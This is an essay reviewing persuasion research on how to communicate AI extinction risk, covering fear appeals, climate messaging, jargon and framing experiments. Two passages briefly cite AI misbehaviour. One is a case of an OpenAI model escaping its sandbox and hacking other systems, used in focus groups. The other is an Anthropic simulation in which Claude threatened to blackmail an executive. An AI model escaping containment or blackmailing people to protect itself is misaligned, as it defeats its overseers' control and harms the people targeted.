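If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, listeners who underestimate the speed of progress should be complacent, because they will think superintelligence is a long way off. This doesn't explain why anyone would become hostile. The experiments Trippenbach and colleagues cite also concern growth in general, not reactions to AI warnings. And a listener may understand exponential growth but doubt that AI progress will follow it.

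The evidence for the third barrier also falls short of the claim it is used to support. The self-reference effect is that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. It doesn't follow that they reject a danger because it has never happened to them. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But the film was American, and most of its audience had never lived in a bombed city. Pictures and other people's stories were apparently enough to influence them, and advocates can supply both for AI.

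Making a danger personal has had mixed results. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a climate experiment with 1,654 people, some of whom read letters that AI had written as though from the future. The letters did no better than a factual report at increasing support for climate policy or willingness to donate, and a more personal version did no better than a less personal one. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports more success at making distant policy risks feel close. Participants wrote about such a future with an AI system's help, though some focused on their own predicament and lost sight of the science funding policy.

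Science fiction gives people reference points for AI, but they may be the wrong ones. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films lead people to put an AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020. Many of them thought that stories about superintelligence and other extremes distracted the public from what the technology could really do. These were experts' opinions about the public, and they predate ChatGPT.

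If films are the cause of the defensiveness, listeners should joke or change the subject more often than they get angry, and real examples should help. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious presented focus groups with one such example, an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", or sealed test environment, and hacked others. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a message that worked with both men and women, and with both conservatives and liberals, placed this case between current problems and future catastrophe. Because the case is real, organisers can cite it to people who say that such things happen only in films.

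A long chain of unfamiliar premises could also lose listeners, as Nanda feared, without making them feel threatened. Even a listener who finds every step plausible may doubt the conclusion. If she gives five premises a 70% chance each, and each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, she should give all five together about 17%. It would be unfair to call her doubt defensive, because it follows from the arithmetic. A listener with this kind of doubt would probably question particular steps. *AI safety for dummies like me*, written by a newcomer, reports that jargon such as "instrumental proxies" made the whole subject seem abstract and like science fiction.

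### Warnings that sound like advertising

Some people distrust the warning because it comes from the AI industry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public, and investors might reasonably suppose that a machine able to wipe out civilisation could also do ordinary office work.

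Other critics made related arguments that autumn. Richard Seymour wrote in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who issue warnings present their own work as supremely important and distract from the damage AI already does. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories impress investors. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) used the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology, and thought it was making the public suspicious. None of these essays measures how many listeners share that suspicion.

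If people do react this way, the speaker should matter more than the order of the message. A student volunteer with no shares in an AI company should arouse less suspicion than a chief executive. Serazio's argument applies even to the volunteer, because he thinks the warning helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to. But this doesn't make the warning false. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030 but valued Coxon's account as evidence of what people inside the companies think. A listener can likewise accept that the speaker is sincere and still ask for the argument behind the warning.

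### Remedies that get in each other's way

Johanna's experiment measured fear, credibility and perceived efficacy in people who had read messages about AI risk. The case for the other mechanisms comes from expert opinion, anecdotes and research on other topics.

| Mechanism | Prediction for an opening with superintelligence | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to self-image | Listeners argue about whether AI will be smarter than they are | Talk about power or control, without the comparison | Borrowed from research on AI help; one volunteer's experience |
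| Reactance | They resist if the speaker pushes them to agree or act | Offer choices and state the purpose openly | Borrowed from general psychology |
| Fear with low efficacy | They avoid or deny the danger | Add a response that could work | Partly measured for AI, with mixed support |
| Reminders of death | They cling to existing beliefs and dismiss the warning | Leave out death | Borrowed, with a poor replication record |
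| Poor intuition for exponential growth | They think the danger is far off | Show how fast AI has already improved | Borrowed from studies of growth in general |
| No personal reference point | They find the danger abstract | Use familiar people and places | Borrowed from memory research; mixed results on other policies |
| Science-fiction associations | They treat it as a film plot | Start with real incidents | Expert opinion and anecdotes |
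| Long chain of premises | They lose the thread or doubt a step | Use fewer steps and plainer words | Anecdotes and arithmetic |
| Suspicion of motive | They dismiss the warning as a sales pitch | Choose an independent speaker and disclose interests | Critics' essays; lower credibility of one frightening article |

An organiser can't follow all of this advice at once. Leaving out death may make a message easier to hear, but it also removes much of the threat that Witte thinks people need to perceive before they will act. Listeners' pride may be spared if the message doesn't compare the machine with human intelligence, but then it no longer explains why this machine would be harder to control than others, and some listeners would take their explanation from films.

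Advice about efficacy conflicts with advice about reactance, because an organiser who tells people exactly what to do may seem to be pushing them. Offering several actions would help with this, but not with the harder problem that nobody has a proven way to control superintelligence. A speaker who promises one to keep listeners calm would be misleading them. If there is good reason to think a particular law would reduce the danger, an honest speaker can say so and admit that it might not be enough.

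Talking about present harms makes AI risk more familiar and less like science fiction, but it also revives the worry, reported by Transformer, that these harms will crowd out discussion of extinction. Choosing a speaker involves a similar trade-off, because the people who know most about what AI company staff believe are insiders, whom critics are also most likely to suspect of self-interest. A student organiser has less to gain, but will probably end up quoting the insiders when a newcomer asks how anyone knows the danger is real.

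## What experiments on health, climate and jargon suggest

Researchers have tested warnings about cancer, car crashes and climate change on many more people than have taken part in experiments on AI risk. Organisers who tell one another to avoid fear, start small or drop the jargon are relying, knowingly or not, on this older work. Some of it supports their advice, but it gives little support to the claim that frightening people makes them stop listening.

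### Frightening people about their health

A "fear appeal" is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. The studies compared people who received a frightening message with people who received less frightening content, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The frightening messages did better by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who got the frightening message would be closer to what it recommended about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear made no difference.

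Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for conditions under which fear backfires, and found none. They distinguished two versions of the idea, familiar from Witte's model, that a warning needs to come with reassurance about efficacy. The evidence supported the weak version, in which a warning without that reassurance helps less, but not the strong version, in which it makes things worse. Very frightening messages also did no worse than moderately frightening ones, as they would if people disengaged once fear passed a certain level.

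The review also offers evidence on whether reminders of death make people dismiss a warning. The message mentioned death in 89 of the 248 studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory about when this would help or hurt, and found support for none of them. These messages were real warnings that recommended an action, so they are closer to what an outreach organiser does than laboratory exercises in which people write about their own death.

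An older review, Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), seems to point the other way. It found that strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behaviour the most, while strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses. This is probably the best evidence for the advice never to frighten people without offering a solution. But both reviews can be right, because a message can annoy some listeners and still persuade on average. In a hypothetical audience of 100, a warning might make 40 people more concerned, leave 50 unchanged and make 10 hostile. Average concern would rise, but the speaker might remember the ten arguments and conclude that the warning failed.

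Neither review clearly separated response efficacy, such as believing that a vaccine prevents tetanus, from self-efficacy, such as believing that you can get to the clinic. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, coded the two separately in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Most of the comparisons came from the 2015 review, which Albarracín also worked on, so the paper largely re-examines the same evidence. The table gives the average advantage of fear appeals over milder messages or none, in standard deviations. Each comparison appears once in the first three rows and once in the last three.

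| What the frightening message told people | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 81 | 0.35 |
| The action may not work | 17 | 0.23 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| You can do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 0.09 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 104 | 0.31 |

Only the first kind of information made a reliable difference. Messages that explained why the action would work had about twice the effect of messages that didn't, while telling people they were capable of it added nothing. The second row is relevant to anyone who wants to be honest about an uncertain remedy. Messages that admitted the action could fail, for instance by warning that a person can catch HIV even while using a condom, did no worse than messages that didn't mention this.

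These are mostly comparisons between studies, though, and studies that include reassurance may differ in many other ways. Only 15 of the 84 papers varied both fear and efficacy within one experiment, and only one of those varied the two kinds of efficacy independently. So the evidence that confidence in oneself doesn't matter is weaker than the number of participants makes it look.

The effect also depended on the subject of the warning. Bigsby and Albarracín report average effects of 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight, but only 0.06 for the environment and other concerns of society. That last figure comes from 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. It is so small that a person who got the frightening message would score higher than one who didn't only about 52% of the time. Extinction from AI is like environmental threats in that nobody can avoid it by changing their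 own habits.

The participants weren't typical of the public either. In about half of the samples they were 18 to 22 years old, and samples were on average 74% female. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better in samples with more women, so an AI club with mostly male members might see a smaller effect. People in an experiment also usually read the message because the researcher asks them to, whereas someone who dislikes a poster can walk past it.

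*How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* reports that critics of fear appeals also have an ethical objection to scaring people on purpose. It cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which messages about preventing disease were more persuasive when they stressed the benefits of acting. Behaviour is harder to change than opinion. A review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reports that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but the only study that counted vaccinations found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

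Individual messages can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. In its summary of the vaccination review, the Communication Initiative lists studies in which fear appeals lowered intentions to vaccinate, and adds that such appeals were less persuasive for COVID-19 vaccines than for others. One possible reason is that people had already taken sides on COVID-19. An average of 0.29 therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular poster will work, but it is evidence against a general rule that frightening openings fail.

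Albarracín warned in Medical Xpress (2015) that fear appeals have a small effect and are no "panacea". She thought that training people in the skills they need would usually work better.

### Apocalyptic climate messages

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because it threatens everyone and some listeners doubt that the danger exists. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) reported the two small experiments that people cite most often against doom-laden messages. They theorized that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable, and doubt disasters that strike the innocent because these threaten that belief.

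In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. They then read a news article about global warming. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire*, half got a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences and half a version that ended with possible solutions. Readers of the hopeful ending became more open to believing in global warming. Readers of the apocalyptic ending who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical.

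The second experiment tried to strengthen or weaken people's belief that the world is just. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how the researchers recruited 45 people online and had them unscramble sentences that either affirmed justice, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", or denied it. Feinberg and Willer report that this experiment also supported their theory.

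An AI that kills everyone would be about as unjust as a disaster can be, so the theory predicts a lot of denial. But these experiments are too small to be strong evidence. The main result of the first depends on how about 50 students with varying beliefs responded to one ending, and the second had only 22 or 23 people in each group. The two endings also differed in more than tone. One described consequences and the other described technology that could reduce emissions, so the hopeful version may have worked because it offered a remedy. In that case, the experiment is evidence for adding a solution, but not for leaving out the disaster.

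Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test between July 2022 and July 2023, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned participants to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage, and analysed data from 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention used what they called "doom and gloom" messaging about the consequences of climate change. Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

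The gloomy message had different effects on different outcomes.

- **Sharing:** it raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention.
- **Belief:** it did not lower average belief in climate change. The best intervention, which made climate change feel closer in time and place, raised belief by only 2.3 points out of 100.
- **Policy support:** it did not lower average support, but it did lower support among people whose initial belief was low to moderate.
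- **Effort:** people who saw it planted fewer trees.

So a campaigner who judges a frightening message by how often people share it could think it a great success while it discourages them from doing anything harder. The sharing result also needs careful interpretation, because participants were offered a fact to share about how much eating less meat and dairy could reduce emissions, not the gloomy message itself.

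The fall in tree planting has at least two explanations. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who have just read about an enormous problem may find planting a few trees futile. But the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience with the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other interventions, not including the gloomy message, now seemed to increase planting.

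The result for policy support is the best evidence here for organisers who fear putting off sceptics. However, Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated people's prior beliefs with a statistical model rather than measuring them, and average belief was about 86 out of 100, so there were relatively few sceptics. To apply the result to AI, an organiser also has to know how many listeners already take the danger seriously, and that number has changed quickly.

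The same experiment offers some support for making a distant danger feel near, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend for AI. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised support for climate policy by 2.6 points, the most of any intervention, so writing a letter may work better than reading one written by an AI. However, writing the letter also reduced tree planting.

### Getting a small yes first

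The volunteer who replied to the Rochester post wanted people to agree with easy statements before they heard strange ones. The closest method psychologists have tested is the foot-in-the-door technique Hurford recommended, which involves making a small request before a larger one.

In one of the classic experiments, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966, a researcher asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in the front garden. About 17% of those who hadn't been contacted before agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half of those who had earlier signed an unrelated petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed. They can't have been carrying over an opinion about road safety, so it's more likely that the first favour made them see themselves as people who help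 with good causes.

Later reviews found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between using the technique and getting agreement at 0.17 under the best conditions. If half of all the people asked say yes, that corresponds to about 58% with the technique and 42% without it. The door-in-the-face technique, which starts with the large request, did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.15. Both techniques worked only for causes that benefit others, and door-in-the-face also required the second request to follow quickly. These results give little support to the idea that starting small is the natural order of persuasion.

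Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, put the effect of a first good act on a second at 0.44 standard deviations, from 37 comparisons in which people received requests to help others. The typical comparison had only about 74 people. In the 176 comparisons from other kinds of study, the average leaned slightly the other way, a pattern psychologists call moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing feel freer to skip the next. A first good act therefore doesn't reliably lead to a second. Ferguson and colleagues included only studies that measured both acts in the same session, so organisers can't learn from the review whether agreeing to a request in September still affects how people respond to another in November.

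Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that the foot-in-the-door technique involves several processes at once, including wanting to be consistent, feeling committed, and reactance, the urge to resist pressure. That might help explain why the technique works in some studies and fails in others. It also suggests that a listener who notices a sequence of leading questions could become harder to persuade.

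The larger problem is that all these experiments measured whether people did what someone asked. People can put up a sign to get rid of the person at the door without changing their minds. Beliefs also depend on reasons in a way that favours don't. A householder who accepts a small sign but refuses a bigger one for the same cause may feel a little inconsistent, but people can accept that software makes mistakes and doubt that it will kill everyone without feeling inconsistent.

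The technique should therefore be more useful for getting people to take part than for changing what they think. An organiser could ask a student to take a leaflet, then to come to a talk, then to join a six-week reading group. The research gives some reason to expect this to work better than asking for the six weeks at once, but almost no reason to think that getting someone to agree with three easy points will make superintelligence more believable to them.

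### Mentioning objections and answering them

A speaker can also prepare listeners for a strange claim by raising their objections first. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of experiments that compared one-sided messages with messages that mentioned opposing arguments. Messages that raised an objection and refuted it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, but outside advertising, those that left the objection unanswered were slightly less persuasive.

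A common objection to concerns about AI risk is that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. Mentioning this objection without answering it gives the audience a reason to relax. If the speaker also explains that a capable system might copy itself to other computers, or that a hospital or a power grid might depend on it, the audience can weigh that against the objection. White and Kross answered common objections in their talk at RIT, an approach that tends to work.

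Some objections can't be fully answered. Nobody can prove that superintelligence will arrive soon or that it would be hostile, so a speaker who claims to have refuted these doubts is overstating the case. An honest speaker would concede what is uncertain and explain why the risk matters anyway. O'Keefe's result suggests that conceding may make a message less persuasive, but the differences were small on average. If the speaker hides an objection, an audience that later finds it elsewhere may wonder why.

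### What jargon does to a reader

The experiments on wording address one of the volunteer's claims more directly, because they changed the vocabulary but not the information. For *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues recruited 650 Americans to read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. One group read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and another read versions with short explanations in place of the terms. Half of the participants could move the mouse over underlined words to see what they meant.

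People who read the jargon version found it harder to read, rating its ease at an average of 4.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.27 for the plain version, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Adding definitions didn't fix this, even though they used the same words as the plain version. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in Social Science Space's *Jargon may be even worse for communicating complexity than you thought* (2020). By the time readers reach a definition, she says, "They already feel like that this message isn't for them."

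Participants then rated how much they resisted the message, how risky the technologies seemed and how much they supported them. The resistance scale covered both arguing against the message and feeling pushed by it, so it is a fair match for the "adversarial defensiveness" the volunteer described. Bullock and colleagues propose the following chain.

1. Plain wording made the text feel easier, by 0.7 points.
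2. Each extra point of ease went with about 0.3 points less resistance.
3. Each point less resistance went with about 0.5 points less perceived risk.

Multiplying the three gives a small effect, about 0.11 points less perceived risk on a seven-point scale. The paper calls it large because the whole statistical model explained 20% of the differences in perceived risk. Only the first link comes from random assignment. People who already dislike robots may find a text about them tiring and also resist it, which would produce the second link even if jargon caused no resistance. Definitions did predict support for the technologies, so they may affect readers in a way that a feeling of ease doesn't capture.

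*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) also reports on 650 participants and appears to describe the same experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The later paper covers how readers saw themselves. Jargon affected how much they identified with the science community, which in turn affected how interested they were in science and how well they thought they understood it. This may matter more than persuasion for a club that hopes to recruit newcomers. A student who hears "mesa-optimiser" and "instrumental convergence" in the first five minutes may conclude that AI safety is for other people, even if they don't think it is wrong.

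Jargon can also please readers, sometimes when it shouldn't. Rogers and Shulman (2025), in *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*, discuss nine experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo in which nearly 6,700 people rated explanations of scientific phenomena. The explanations were either complete or circular, and each was written in plain words or in jargon. Jargon affected people's ratings of an explanation differently from their understanding of it. Even when an audience calls a talk fascinating, organisers should therefore check what people understood.

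### What should carry over to extinction

The advice on jargon is the most likely to apply to AI risk. The technologies in the experiment were new and slightly alarming, one of them was a form of AI, and unfamiliar words are probably just as hard to read in a paragraph about superintelligence. But plain wording won't make the conclusion less strange, as the Forum commenter's jargon-free sentence about killing all the humans showed.

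The findings on fear should carry over less well, because AI advocates have no equivalent of a vaccine or sunscreen to offer. Writing to a lawmaker about AI hardly changes a person's own risk unless many other people write too, the lawmaker acts and the law works. The very small average effect for environmental and social topics may reflect this problem.

In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, reassuring people that they were able to act added nothing, but evidence that the action would work helped. This adds to the difficulty for AI outreach, because organisers can easily show people how to write to a lawmaker, with a template and an address, but can't easily show that writing will work. They might do better to spend less time explaining how to send the letter and more on what a particular law would require of companies and why that would reduce the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that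 fear appeals work better for things people do once than for things they must keep doing, which is somewhat encouraging for letter-writing, though not for changing career.

Human extinction has no past case, which causes a different problem. In the health studies, messages worked better when they stressed both how bad the harm was and how likely it was to strike the listener. Campaigners can tell women how many of them will get breast cancer, and most listeners will know somebody who has had it. Advocates can easily explain how bad extinction would be, but they have only arguments and experts' estimates to show how likely it is. Health researchers also seldom have to persuade anyone that cancer exists, so their experiments reveal little about persuading listeners who think the threat is imaginary. The climate experiments are a better guide here because they measured belief as well as action.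 In the largest of them, even the best message changed belief by about two points.

People can see floods and heatwaves, though, and the news has covered climate change for decades. Most participants already believed in it, so a brief message could change little. People who have never thought about superintelligence might be much easier to sway, in either direction. An experiment on AI messages would therefore have to record participants' beliefs before they read anything. It would also have to measure belief, policy support and effort separately, because the gloomy message that made people more willing to share a climate fact also led them to plant fewer trees.

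## Randomised experiments on how AI risk is presented

Outreach organisers worry that talk of extinction puts people off, while some critics of the AI industry worry that it draws attention to an imaginary superintelligence and away from the biased software and deepfakes that already do harm. Hanna and Bender argued along these lines in Scientific American in 2023, and a Nature editorial made a similar case that year. The critics add that this focus suits technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) called the claim that such talk distracts people the "distraction hypothesis" and tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people.

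Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments online in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five, with the opening lines of the stories, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. They assigned people to the groups at random, so that the groups would be alike on average and any later difference would probably come from the headlines.

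The participants then rated AI's *capability* to cause various outcomes, the *likelihood* of each outcome within ten years, and its *impact* if it happened. The February study covered capability, the May study likelihood and impact, and the June study all three.

### What the extinction headlines did

Readers who saw these headlines rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. This suggests that the headlines didn't make most readers defensive, since defensiveness should have lowered their ratings. Similarly, in Johanna's experiment, the most frightening article raised perceived risk the most.

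On a ten-point scale, the June increase was 0.31 points, but the evidence for it was weaker. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false positives on average, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. The ten-point result had an unadjusted p-value of 0.04, meaning a 4% chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment raised it to 0.25.

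People can also believe that AI is capable of catastrophe without expecting one. The effects on existential risk that Hoes and Gilardi report are all about capability. They asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and later suspected that this wording mixed up several judgements. An organiser who wants students to change career needs them to think the danger is reasonably likely, and a rise in perceived capability doesn't show that they do.

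The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of *immediate* harms, which is what the distraction hypothesis is about.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
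| Impact, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven changes is a fall, and it is one the critics would predict, because biased hiring software may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the fall did not recur in the larger June study. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for June of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42. The designs differed, though, because each participant rated one statement about each kind of outcome in May and all the statements in June.

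In June, people in every group rated existential risks lower than immediate ones on both capability and likelihood. Gilardi summed this up in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* by saying that people are much more worried about present risks. However, someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 would also rate it unlikely within ten years. Oddly, participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, although a catastrophe for all of humanity would surely be worse than biased software. Perhaps people struggle to judge the impact of something they don't expect to happen.

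### Attention, money and institutions

Warnings about extinction could distract institutions from problems such as biased software even if they don't distract readers, because a foundation can't spend the same money on both. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines this possibility, arguing that narratives about AI shape institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It distinguishes three camps. People who fear extinction want alignment research and global containment, "accelerationists" want less regulation, and critical scholars want attention to surveillance, exploited workers and racial bias.

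Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but consider the question open for funding, regulators' attention and institutional agendas. To answer it, researchers would have to examine grants, hearings and laws rather than survey newspaper readers, and work out what institutions would have done without warnings about extinction.

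*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, replies that the two concerns rarely conflict because measures that reduce one kind of harm usually either help with the other or don't affect it, though it concedes that people with limited resources have to choose. Both points can be true, since a law that makes companies test their systems might help with both bias and loss of control, while a research grant usually goes to one or the other.

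Transformer described the reverse problem, that reading about biased software could make people less concerned about superintelligence. This should be more relevant to organisers who prefer mild openings. Hoes and Gilardi discuss results only for the extinction headlines, so those results don't show whether it happens.

### Changing the words or changing the content

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared texts with the same content but different language. Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as though it were a person, and critics fear that it leads people to overestimate AI. Between January and May 2026, the researchers paid Americans with no computing background to read seven or eight pages about recommendation systems or about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The anthropomorphic version said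 that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The difference in wording had little or no effect on readers' views about who is responsible for AI's harms, whether AI will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. This is some evidence that wording doesn't matter much when the content stays the same. But Hou and colleagues changed only one feature of the wording, in texts that took no side on AI. The choice of verb might affect readers more in a warning about a machine that "wants" to escape.

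To check that a single reading session could change people's views, the researchers gave another 100 people a "Doomsday" packet and included 97 of them in the analysis. The packet contained excerpts from an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. After reading it, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

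Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

The result for society is fairly convincing, although the researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, not with the other groups. The result for safety testing is weaker because the questions before and after the reading were different and came in a fixed order. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have fallen even without the packet. Comparing the Doomsday group with readers of the neutral packets would have helped rule this out.

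The result was inconclusive on whether humans may lose control of AI, the topic closest to extinction. So a text about catastrophe made people think worse of AI, but it is unclear whether it made them more likely to believe its central warning. A newcomer who says "I hate AI" after a talk may not have accepted the argument about superintelligence.

Organisers complain that people stop listening, and a comprehension test offers some evidence on this too. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right, which removed 3% of the people who read the Doomsday packet, about 5% of those who read about recommendation systems and 16% of those who read about language models. The alarming packet evidently didn't make people stop paying attention, though its questions may have been easier, and the $16.50 participants earned may have kept them reading.

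Hou and colleagues expected alarming material to have an effect partly because of an earlier American experiment, from May 2024, which used mock news articles of about 400 words. A gloomy article about jobs, health care, public safety and education lowered readers' expectations of AI in these areas by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while a hopeful article raised them by 0.40. The gloomy article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. Warnings about everyday harms can therefore change opinion, but the experiment did not test an article about extinction for comparison.

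The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. This rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. If people who dislike gloomy news are more likely to skip the article, excluding them would make it look more persuasive than it is.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some read about a single victim and others read statistics. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after stories about a single victim, apparently because people found them more vivid.

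None of the stories was about extinction, but the most compelling one, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. This suggests that people can find a danger vivid before it has happened, though Trippenbach and colleagues' third barrier might lead one to expect otherwise. One commenter warned against making concern the goal, since people can become more concerned without learning anything true about the risk.

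### Job losses and petitions

Organisers who open with present harms often hope that concern about jobs will lead people to demand action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested a version of this idea on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They wrote three statements about automation and AI, none of which mentioned extinction, and attributed them to a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one mentioned both possibilities. The control group read no statement.

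In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The statements had a different effect on people's willingness to act. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, had no significant effect on this, while the optimistic and balanced ones reduced it by 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore fits only the optimistic and balanced statements.

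The balanced statement increased demand for political action but made people less willing to sign a petition, which makes it an awkward choice for a careful organiser. Perhaps hearing both sides left people unsure which petition to choose. They may also have thought that politicians should deal with something so complicated. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. Some of the increase probably came from getting people to think about AI at all.

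Battiston and colleagues also gave participants a link to real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% of all participants did. The researchers couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement changed the number who signed.

### After the survey ends

Around two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found that the statements no longer affected policy preferences. Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had collapsed in between, which may have made people forget a short text about robots. Most outreach also has to compete with the news, so a brief message may need repeating.

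Experiments on political persuasion by AI give another reason for caution. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one open conversation in a survey moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion during everyday chatbot use had very little effect, possibly because users rarely got into conversations where the chatbot could persuade them.

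A change of opinion may also be a poor predictor of what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that most increased petition signing or donations. Hoes and Gilardi included support for a petition and signing one among their outcomes, but their article doesn't discuss those results, so the extinction headlines could have raised concern without getting anybody to act.

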